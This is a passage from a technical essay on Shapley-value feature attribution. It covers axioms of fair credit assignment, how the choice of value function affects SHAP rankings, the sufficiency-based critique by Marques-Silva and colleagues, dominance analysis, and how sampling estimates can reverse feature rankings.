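All four rules are efficient, symmetric and additive, and all except the Shapley value give money to null players in some games. The pattern Dimitrov and Sun describe therefore does not distinguish the second rule from the fourth. Most people would presumably reject the fourth, which pays nothing to the owner of the only right glove, and the fair-treatment axiom excludes it. A direct test would be to ask people to divide the gains in games where one player is ahead in some comparisons and behind in none.

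Dimitrov and Sun themselves offer a theoretical argument for equal division. They suggest that people in collectivist cultures may care more about blending in with a group than standing out, and they turn this motive into an axiom. This preference would conflict with strict fair treatment but not with the weak version.

The glove example comes from *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations* by Nizri, Azaria and Hazon. They find it plausible that the right-glove owner should get more, but they expect people to object to a payment four times as large as each of the others. That objection is to the amounts and would not change their order.

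Their remedy is to explain the division with a program that splits the game into simpler ones, the pieces u_T from the proof that the Shapley value is unique, and outputs reasons in words for how each is divided. For one piece of the glove game, the reasons are that the second left-glove owner contributes nothing and that the other two should share $12 equally.

Nizri and colleagues tested the program with 630 participants and six games. Each participant saw two games with a proposed Shapley division and said how far they agreed that it was fair. The division came with one of six accompaniments:

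- the program's full explanation
- the same simpler games without the verbal explanation
- a split into simpler games by a rule of thumb
- a verbal explanation by a rule of thumb
- a general statement of the Shapley value's benefits
- no explanation

The full explanation received the highest fairness ratings in all six games. This suggests that people find the axioms acceptable when they see them applied to simple cases, but a detailed justification may also make any division look fairer. Testing this second explanation would require an equally detailed justification of a division that breaks the axioms.

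The explanations rely on efficiency, symmetry, additivity and zero credit for null players, but never on fair treatment. They would also be unwieldy for text, because a ten-word review can split into as many as 1,023 pieces. The relevance order allows a much shorter statement, such as that "truly" adds at least as much as "film" whatever other words are present, but it justifies only the order of their credits.

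## Relevance depends on the value function

"Truly" is more relevant than "film" only under one way of scoring a review with words missing. Masking words differently gives a different value function, which may change their order. We can show this with the function f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 2), masking a feature by resetting it to a baseline value.

| Baseline | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|
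| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the baseline (0, 0), feature 2 is more relevant, so fair treatment requires it to get at least as much credit as feature 1. With the baseline (0, 2), feature 2 already has its baseline value, so masking it changes nothing and it is a null feature. The axiom then requires feature 1 to get at least as much credit as feature 2. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom in both cases, giving features 1 and 2 credits of 1 and 2 with the first baseline, and 1 and 0 with the second. Both attributions are correct, since the first explains why the output is 3 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is 3 instead of 2.

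### Three ways to fill in a masked feature

A fixed baseline replaces each masked feature with one chosen value, such as a grey pixel. A data average fills the masked features with values from other records, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. A conditional average does the same, but only with records that match the input on the unmasked features.

Suppose a bank's model adds 0.5 to an applicant's score for having a job and 0.1 for being a manager. Half of all applicants have a job, one in ten is a manager, and every manager has a job. The table shows a manager's scores relative to the score with both features masked.

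| How masked features are filled | Job alone | Manager alone | Both | More relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: no job, not a manager | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | job |
| Fixed: job, not a manager | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | manager |
| Data average | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | job |
| Conditional average | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.34 | manager |

Under the data average, each feature's credit depends on how much the applicant differs from the other records. If the bank compared this applicant only with people who have jobs, the job would become a null feature. Molnar's 2025 newsletter post *SHAP Interpretations Depend on Background Data* is subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA".

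The conditional average reverses the order for another reason. Every manager has a job, so "manager" alone scores as much as both features together. This would be true even if the model ignored management status. The two features would then be interchangeable, and equal treatment would give half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The data average avoids this, but it requires running the model on managers without jobs, who don't exist.

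Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing such problems adds further complexity, including the need for causal reasoning. The fair-treatment axiom does not help in choosing the value function v, because it applies only once v is fixed.

### The critique by Marques-Silva and Huang

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to the averages that SHAP uses. They judge relevance by minimal sufficient sets of features, which logic-based explanation calls abductive explanations, and they call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one. Because the exact values have this problem, better sampling would not solve it.

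*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a small classifier with three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 4 if x₂ = 0 and 7 if x₂ = 1. In all other cases, it is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), which has output 1.

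Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, and changing x₁ to 0 always changes it, so the only minimal sufficient set is {1}, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. SHAP's value function instead averages the output over all inputs that agree with (1, 1, 2) on the features kept, treating the 12 possible inputs as equally likely. With only feature 2 kept, the six outputs are 0, 7, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 5/3.

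| Features kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| all | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the average by 0.42 when it comes first and by 0.67 when it joins feature 2. It raises the average by 0.5 when it joins feature 3 or both other features. With the Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these contributions sum to exactly 0. Feature 1 therefore gets no credit, even though it alone determines the prediction, while feature 2 gets 0.083 and feature 3 gets −0.5.

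*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) compares the first classifier with a second that replaces the outputs 4 and 7 with 2 and 3. The two classifiers give the same output whenever x₁ = 1, but the credits change to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222.

### Why this does not contradict fair treatment

In the first classifier, feature 1 scores higher than feature 3, both alone and when paired with feature 2. Feature 2 also scores higher than feature 3 when each is alone, and the two tie when paired with feature 1. Fair treatment therefore requires features 1 and 2 to each get at least as much credit as feature 3, and they do. Features 1 and 2 are incomparable, because feature 2 scores higher alone and feature 1 scores higher when paired with feature 3.

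The critics rank feature 3 first because they compare absolute values, whereas the axiom applies to signed credits. The zero for feature 1 doesn't break an axiom either, because null features must get zero credit but other features can get it too.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give another example, in which the axiom requires the ranking they object to. The model has two yes-or-no features and returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. In one version, it returns −0.5 for the input (0, 0) and 1.5 for (0, 1). The input to explain is (1, 1), so feature 1 again guarantees the output by itself and feature 2 is irrelevant in their sense. But the average output is 1 with feature 1 kept and 1.25 with feature 2 kept. With two features this is the only comparison, so feature 2 is more relevant under SHAP's value function. Every rule that satisfies fair treatment, not just the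 Shapley value, must therefore give feature 2 at least as much credit as feature 1. The Shapley credits are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2.

The disagreement is therefore about the value function v. Sufficiency depends on whether a feature's value helps guarantee the prediction, while SHAP's averages measure how far that value moves the expected output.

The trouble with the three-feature classifier comes partly from treating class labels as numbers. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 are only names for classes, their average means nothing, and renaming 4 and 7 should not affect the credits. Marques-Silva describes a compromise that removes this problem by defining v(S) as the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features outside S vary. For both classifiers, this probability is 1 if feature 1 is fixed and 1/2 if it isn't. Features 2 and 3 are then null, and feature 1 gets all the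 credit. The usual value function for images and texts, the probability of one class, also avoids averaging labels.

This compromise also limits what fair treatment can require. Suppose feature j belongs to a minimal sufficient set X, feature i is irrelevant, and every input has positive probability. Let S be X without j. Adding j to S raises the probability to 1, but adding i does not. If S∪{i} were sufficient, it would contain a minimal sufficient set. Because i is irrelevant, that set would exclude i and lie inside S, but S is not sufficient. Feature j therefore scores higher than i in at least one comparison, so i can never be at least as relevant as j. If the Shapley value still ranks i above j, the two features are incomparable.

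### How common the conflicts are

Marques-Silva reports counts for all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output.

| Conflict between SHAP and sufficiency | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets nonzero credit | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature gets more credit, in absolute value, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero credit | 11.90% |
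| An irrelevant feature gets the most credit of all, in absolute value | 1.90% |

Here, a feature is "relevant" if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Each function has 16 inputs and is counted if a conflict occurs on any of them, so the percentages overstate how often a user would meet a conflict. Cases of the second kind make up 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about one in ten. The last kind occurs in about one in 630 combinations.

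The compromise value function does not remove these conflicts, because for a yes-or-no output it gives the same credits as the usual averages, except that the signs flip when the prediction is "no". By the argument above, each case of the second kind involves an incomparable pair or depends on ignoring the signs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, respond to the objection that their first examples were all Boolean by adding classifiers with more than two feature values and more than two classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to models whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so sudden jumps in the output don't cause these failures.

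### The case for averages

A defender of SHAP can reply that a nonzero credit for an irrelevant feature is often informative. In Marques-Silva's example, a classifier returns 1 if any of four features is 1, and the input is (0, 0, 0, 1). Feature 4 guarantees the output, so the other three are irrelevant. The averages give feature 4 a credit of 0.234 and each of the others −0.057. The negative credits are reasonable if the user wants to know how each value moved the expected output, because every zero makes an output of 1 less likely.

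*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects a defence of this kind, in which the sign of a credit shows the direction of a feature's influence. In its example, the feature with the largest absolute credit plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. This objection is convincing for a user who asks what guarantees the prediction, but less so for one who asks about expected outputs, which the feature does affect.

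The same reply applies to the two classifiers that differ only when x₁ = 0, at least if their outputs are quantities instead of labels. For the classifier with outputs of 4 and 7, the average output when x₁ = 0 is 1.83, so having x₁ = 1 lowers the expected output to 1. For the one with outputs of 2 and 3, the average is 0.83, so having x₁ = 1 raises it to 1. A user who wants to know what x₁ contributed therefore has reason to expect different answers for the two classifiers.

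Still, the word "influence" encourages the confusion. Marques-Silva quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose 2010 paper helped bring Shapley values into machine learning, as promising zero credit to a feature with "no influence on the prediction". This is true if influence means changing some average, but many readers probably take it to mean changing the predicted class for the input being explained.

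### A value function based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the averages with

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

Irrelevant features are null under this value function, because adding one to an insufficient set never makes that set sufficient. But a member of a minimal sufficient set is never null, because removing it from that set lowers the score from 1 to 0.

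Adding features never lowers this score, because fixing more features cannot undo a guarantee. As shown earlier, fair treatment for such value functions gives null features no more credit than any other feature. The strict axiom gives them less credit than every feature in a minimal sufficient set, and the exact Shapley value satisfies this axiom.

| Model | Shapley credits from averages | Shapley credits from sufficiency |
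|---|---|---|
| Three features, with outputs 4 and 7 | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Three features, with outputs 2 and 3 | 0.278, 0.028, −0.222 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two features | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Four features, with {1, 2} as the only minimal sufficient set | 0, 0, −0.042, −0.208 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

In the last model, also from Marques-Silva and colleagues, the choice of rule still matters once the value function is settled. The equal surplus value (ES) would give each of the four features 0.25, which the weak axiom allows. FESP would give 0.5 to each irrelevant feature and nothing to the other two. The Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices would give the same credits as the Shapley value here, though they can reverse the order of some pairs of features in other models.

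### The corrected scores and their cost

If a score is zero for exactly the irrelevant features, computing it also shows which features are irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is irrelevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Computing such a score is therefore also hard in general.

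Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their program nuSHAP by testing sufficiency on a sample of inputs. A set S of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that agrees with the original on S gets the same prediction as the original. The time for one test grows with the number of features times the number of sampled inputs. The program then averages marginal contributions over enough randomly chosen orders to keep the error of an estimated credit below 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5%. An irrelevant feature gets exactly zero credit because it contributes nothing in any order.

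That guarantee covers only the sample, so the corrected scores also depend on which inputs are sampled. In one of Marques-Silva's illustrations, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) with prediction 1, and the sample contains four inputs with prediction 0: (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). None of them has x₁ = 1, and none has both x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2, 4}. The Shapley credits are 2/3 for feature 1, 1/6 each for features 2 and 4, and 0 for feature 3. If the sample also included (0, 1, 0, 1) with prediction 0, {2, 4} would no longer be sufficient without feature 3, and the credits would be 3/4 for feature 1 and 1/12 for each of the others. Feature 3 would change from a null feature to one interchangeable with features 2 and 4.

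Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular data sets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two methods agreed on the five highest-ranked features, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first places. Two lists with the same five features in opposite orders score 0.42.

| Data set | Features | Mean agreement | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
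|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of the tests. The figures support this only if one accepts sufficiency as the right standard. Otherwise, they show that the choice of value function can almost completely change which features rank highest. nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven data sets. It reused the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so its times may leave out part of the work. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still called the program a prototype.

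Huang and colleagues' objection to counting minimal sufficient sets also applies here, because a set that almost guarantees the prediction scores 0. For an image, guaranteeing the prediction under every possible filling of the masked pixels would probably require fixing most of the picture, which would leave little to distinguish one region from another. The score that Huang and colleagues base on excluded adversarial examples takes polynomial time to compute for decision trees. However, the method needs every minimal set of features that can change the prediction, and for other models the number of these sets can grow exponentially.

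## How often the axiom applies

For a given value function, the fair-treatment axiom restricts the credits of two features only if one scores at least as high as the other in every comparison. With n features, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons. An image cut into a 14-by-14 grid has 196 patches, so each of its 19,110 pairs has 2¹⁹⁴ comparisons, or about 2.5 × 10⁵⁸.

### From coin tosses to additive models

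Suppose that an independent coin toss decided each comparison. With n features, a pair would be comparable only if all the tosses came up the same, which has probability 2 · (1/2)^(2ⁿ⁻²). This probability is 1/2 for three features, 1/128 for five and 2⁻²⁵⁵ for ten. Under this model, the axiom would almost never apply to a real picture or text.

Additive models, which add up one fixed weight per feature, are the opposite extreme because every pair of features is comparable, as in a weighted voting game. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) describes a council of 15 in which a motion needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. The rule is the same if each permanent member has seven votes, every other member has one, and a motion needs 39 votes to pass. All 105 pairs of members are therefore comparable, even though each pair involves 8,192 comparisons.

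Real models lie between the two, because comparisons in similar coalitions tend to agree. Two comparisons that point in opposite directions are enough to show that a pair is incomparable. It is much harder to prove that a pair is comparable, which requires checking every comparison or knowing something about the model's structure. If 60 randomly chosen comparisons all favour the same feature, a user can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5% of all comparisons go the other way.

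### Comparable pairs in real models

Statisticians have measured comparability as "complete dominance". In dominance analysis, the features are the predictors in a regression, and v(S) is R², the share of variation explained by a regression on only the predictors in S. One predictor completely dominates another if adding it to any set of the remaining predictors gives at least as high an R² as adding the other to the same set. This definition, stated formally in *Revenue-based Attribution Modeling for Online Advertising* (2017), is the same as the relevance order.

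Baeli, Hichy and colleagues call complete dominance "difficult to reach" in *Comparing the Relative Importance of Predictors of Intention to Use Bicycles* (2022). They asked 294 Italians about six possible influences on their intention to commute by bicycle. Their published correlations are enough to calculate R² for any set of these predictors. The table shows the results for the three strongest.

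| Predictor already included | With habits | With attitude | With financial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.176 |
| attitude | 0.372 | – | 0.383 |
| habits | – | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| financial incentives | 0.415 | 0.383 | – |

Habits explain much more than incentives when each is the only predictor, but slightly less when attitude is already included, so the two are incomparable. Attitude and incentives are also incomparable, because their order reverses once habits are included. When the calculation is repeated for all six predictors, ten of the 15 pairs are comparable. If a coin toss decided which predictor explained more in each comparison, the chance that any given pair is comparable would be one in 32,768.

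*Comparing Facets of Emotion Dysregulation as Daily Cannabis Use Predictors* found a similar mixture. Poor impulse control and a lack of strategies for managing emotions each completely dominated difficulty pursuing goals and lack of emotional awareness. Neither of the two stronger facets dominated the other.

These are simple regression models, and machine-learning models usually allow more interactions. Liu and colleagues scored every coalition of the 15 features in their material-strength data but published only the resulting rankings. Some incomparable pairs can still be identified from the rankings, because if two rules satisfy fair treatment and rank a pair in opposite orders, neither feature can be at least as relevant as the other. With LightGBM, the equal surplus value (ES) and the exact Shapley value rank seven of the 105 pairs in opposite orders, including water and curing age.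 Adding the ranking from the rule that doubles a coalition's weight with each feature raises the number of proven incomparable pairs to more than a quarter of the total. The true number could be much higher, since rules can also agree on an incomparable pair.

Adding a predictor to a regression can make a comparable pair incomparable, but never the reverse, because all the old comparisons remain and new ones are added. It also increases the number of models to fit. Noe, Wild and colleagues (2026), in *Relative importance of psychosocial and organizational predictors of burnout among European researchers*, fitted 4,095 models for 12 predictors and noted that three more would have raised the number to 32,767.

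### A weaker premise for linear rules

Under any ESL value (an efficient, symmetric and linear rule) that satisfies the axiom, a feature gets at least as much credit as another if its average lead over the other is zero or positive at every coalition size. This holds even if the feature trails in some individual coalitions and so doesn't meet the axiom's premise. The reason is that the gap between the two features' credits is a weighted sum of these average leads, and the axiom rules out negative weights.

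Dominance analysts call this weaker relation conditional dominance. It requires n − 1 conditions, whereas complete dominance requires 2ⁿ⁻². If each average lead were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, two features out of ten would be ordered with probability 1/256 instead of 2⁻²⁵⁵. In the cannabis study, impulse control conditionally dominated every other facet, including the one it did not completely dominate. Every ESL value that satisfies fair treatment would therefore give impulse control at least as much credit as any other facet.

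When the average leads have different signs, the choice of rule determines the order. Suppose that in a five-word text, "gripping" scores 0.05 less than "fine" when each stands alone but 0.20 more in each of the seven other comparisons. The Shapley value averages the leads over the four coalition sizes, so "gripping" gets about 0.14 more credit. ES uses only the scores of single words, so "gripping" gets 0.05 less. Both rules satisfy the axiom here because the words are incomparable.

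A feature that leads in most coalitions usually gets more credit under the Shapley value, but the size of each lead also matters. If "gripping" trailed "fine" by 0.50 when each word appeared alone and led by only 0.01 in the other seven comparisons, its Shapley value would be about 0.12 lower, because the single-word comparison has a quarter of the total weight.

When complete dominance fails, dominance analysts often rely on such an average, which they call general dominance. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) equates this average with the Shapley value of R². Baeli and colleagues concluded from their dominance analysis that habits were the main predictor, with incentives and attitude close behind. The averages rank the features in each incomparable pair, but the ranking depends on how much weight each coalition gets.

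### Phrases and clusters of regions

A reader may also want to compare one phrase with another, or an object in a picture with its background. The axiom that Béal and colleagues call coalitional desirability extends fair treatment to any two groups R and T that share no features:

if v(C∪R) ≥ v(C∪T) for every coalition C outside both groups, then the credits in R must add up to at least as much as the credits in T

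The earlier example with three interchangeable features shows why no efficient rule can satisfy this condition. The proof for n features also uses interchangeable features, any one of which alone scores higher than all the others together. Each feature must get v(N)/n, so the axiom requires v(N)/n ≥ (n − 1) · v(N)/n, which fails for n ≥ 3 if v(N) is positive. The published proof assumes only that v(N) is nonzero, but v(N) must be positive, because the inequality holds when v(N) is negative.

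The conflict also arises when adding features never lowers the score. If any one of "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" brings the score to 0.8 and the others then add nothing, one word alone gives the same score as the other two together. Coalitional desirability would then require that word's credit of 0.267 to be at least the other two words' combined credit of 0.533.

The per-head version, which compares the groups' averages per member, leaves equal division as the only efficient and additive rule for three or more features. By additivity, the proof needs to consider only value functions in which a single coalition S has a nonzero score:

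- Suppose S is not the full input. Compare one feature i with the group of all the others. If S is neither of these groups, both score zero, so i's credit must equal the others' average. The credits add up to v(N) = 0, so i gets 0.
- If S is {i} or N∖{i}, the same argument gives every other feature 0, and efficiency then gives i 0 as well.
- If S is the full input, all the features are interchangeable and get equal credit.

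Only the score of the full input therefore affects the credits, and every feature gets v(N)/n. If the axiom is restricted to groups of equal size, efficient and additive rules other than equal division can satisfy it, but only when the input has fewer than five features. For two or three features, the restricted axiom is the same as ordinary fair treatment. For four features, Béal and colleagues give an example of such a rule.

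The Shapley value can violate even the equal-size version of the axiom. For example, a text might score 0.6 if it contains both "top" and "notch", 0.5 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and the higher of the two scores if it meets both conditions. "Top" and "notch" then score higher as a pair than "superb" and "brilliant", but in a text with all four words their Shapley credits add up to only about 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the other pair. "Superb" and "brilliant" get more credit because either word can raise the score without the other, whereas "top" and "notch" must appear together.

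Treating each phrase as a single feature avoids the problem. The value function then has two features, and the Shapley value gives 0.35 to "top notch" and 0.25 to "superb, brilliant". A user who wants to compare phrases or image regions should therefore mask each one as a unit instead of adding the credits of its words or pixels.

### How sampling reverses a correct order

An estimate of the Shapley value can reverse a comparable pair. For example, in the two-word review "great fun", "great" scores 0.6 alone, "fun" scores 0.5, and together they score 0.7. "Great" adds 0.6 to an empty review and 0.2 to "fun". "Fun" adds 0.5 to an empty review and 0.1 to "great". The Shapley values are the averages of these amounts, 0.4 for "great" and 0.3 for "fun".

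Suppose a method draws a separate coalition for each word and happens to add "great" to a review containing only "fun", and "fun" to an empty review. It then estimates 0.2 for "great" and 0.5 for "fun". The mistake comes from adding the two words to different coalitions. The table compares four ways of drawing one sample.

| Sample | Chance that "fun" ranks first | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
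| a separate coalition for each word | 1/4 | 0.08 |
| one random order for both words | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| one coalition for both, which may contain either word | 1/6 | 0.053 |
| one coalition for both, which contains neither word | 0 | 0 |

A single random order does worst because it always adds one word before the other. Adding each word separately to a coalition that contains neither always ranks them correctly.

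The same method works for any comparable pair of features i and j. It samples a coalition S that contains neither, averages what i adds to S with what i adds to S∪{j}, and does the same for j with the roles swapped. The difference between the two averages is exactly v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}), which is one of the comparisons in the relevance order. If i is at least as relevant as j, this difference is never negative, so even an estimate from one sample cannot give j more credit than i.

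This protects only the pair for which the method chose S. In a longer text, a coalition that excludes "great" and "fun" may contain one word of another pair but not the other. Using every coalition of a given size protects all pairs, because swapping two features in any of these coalitions gives a coalition that is also in the sample. This is computationally feasible only for the smallest and largest sizes, which ES and FESP use.

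Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) use the third kind of sample in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*. They draw one coalition and measure every feature against it, adding the feature if it is absent and removing it if it is present. This takes n + 1 scores for n marginal contributions, while drawing a separate coalition for each feature takes 2n. Two features can still come out in the wrong order when the coalition contains only one of them.

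Their analysis explains why an accurate estimate can still give a poor ranking. The average squared error of the credits depends only on how much each feature's own marginal contributions vary. But the variance of the difference between two features is

σᵢⱼ² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 · Cov(i, j)

where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of their sampled contributions, and Cov(i, j) measures how far those contributions rise and fall together. Sharing a coalition tends to raise the covariance, which lowers the chance of a reversal without making either credit more accurate.

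Kolpaczki and colleagues tested this on games small enough for exact calculation, including ImageNet pictures and film reviews with 14 features each. They measured how far a method's choice of the top k features fell short of the correct one. The error fell when all features joined coalitions of the same size, and fell again when they shared the same coalition. Reusing the scores helped most. The resulting method found the top features much more reliably than sampling random orders, but its credits were slightly less accurate.

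### Guarantees for estimated rankings

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, ask which fairness axioms survive estimation. They replace strict fair treatment with approximate desirability. If i is strictly more relevant than j, its estimated credit may still be lower, but by less than

(ε₁ · |φᵢ| + ε₂) + (ε₁ · |φⱼ| + ε₂)

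where ε₁ sets the allowed error relative to each Shapley value and ε₂ sets an absolute allowance. With Shapley values of 0.20 and 0.18, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the estimate for i may fall almost 0.058 below the estimate for j. The relaxed axiom therefore permits the reversals that fair treatment forbids, as long as they are small.

The guarantee depends on a "fidelity score" for each feature, which is (|φᵢ| + ε₂/ε₁)² divided by the variance of the estimate. If there are n features and the lowest score is f, the estimates satisfy approximate versions of desirability, equal treatment and the null-feature axiom with probability at least 1 − n/(ε₁² · f). For ten features, ε₁ = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, f must be at least 20,000, so the standard error of each estimate must be at most about 0.7% of |φᵢ| + ε₂/ε₁.

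The number of samples that this guarantee requires grows with the square of n. Zhou and colleagues describe a second bound, for independently estimated credits, as linear in n, but one of its factors also grows roughly in proportion to n, so it is roughly quadratic too. For ten features at the 95% level, the two bounds differ by about 2%. Neither bound includes the covariance between estimates, so neither reflects how sharing coalitions between estimates can prevent reversals.

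Zhou and colleagues' method, greedy active estimation, tries to raise the lowest fidelity score by assigning each new sample to the feature whose score is currently lowest. It also learns which coalition sizes to sample most. In one experiment, the researchers duplicated 50 training examples and estimated the value of each of the resulting 100 to a classifier. Existing estimators often gave identical examples clearly different values. The new method did so less often but did not eliminate the problem.

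They also counted reversed pairs. In the feature-attribution test, a random forest classified wines from seven features, which form 21 pairs. The published counts include each reversed pair twice, so the table gives half of each count. The table also includes a test with ten contributors of hotel reviews, who form 45 pairs.

| Estimator | Wine: reversed pairs out of 21 | Hotel reviews: reversed pairs out of 45 |
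|---|---|---|
| random orders | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| stratified sampling | 0 | 7.2 |
| improved KernelSHAP | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| greedy active estimation | 0 to 0.4 | 1.4 to 2.4 |

These are averages over five trials, and the ranges cover four settings of the new method. KernelSHAP's ranking of the contributors was hardly better than chance. The contributors' true values were probably close together, since each held 100 randomly chosen reviews. The counts cover all pairs, whether or not the relevance order ranks them, so they measure errors in the Shapley ranking rather than violations of fair treatment.

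Later methods are designed to guarantee the ranking directly. *SHAP@k* (2023) identifies the k highest-ranked features with a set probability of being approximately right. It samples until the confidence intervals of the selected features no longer overlap with those of the rest. Kolpaczki and colleagues combined this stopping rule with shared coalitions to find the top five features within an error of 0.0005, with 99% probability. This averaged about 108,000 model runs for the pictures and 568,000 for the film reviews, whereas scoring every coalition of 14 features takes only 16,384 runs and gives the exact ranking. For a set of German credit records with 20 features, the combination took about 16,000 runs, compared with about a million for exact calculation.

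*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) instead tests a ranking after the estimates are complete. It reports how many of the top places are statistically secure at an error rate the user chooses. The guarantee depends on the estimation errors being approximately normal.

All such guarantees require many more samples when two credits are close. Under the error bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), with ten features and scores between 0 and 1, separating the top features from the rest with 95% probability takes about 19,000 random orders if the gap at the cut-off is 0.05, and about 480,000 if it is 0.01. If a trained model supplies the scores instead of the true value function, the model's error adds to the bound, and further sampling does not reduce that error. For two interchangeable features the gap is zero, so no number of samples can establish which should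 rank higher. Any ranking that separates them is due to chance in the sampling, even if each estimate is very accurate.
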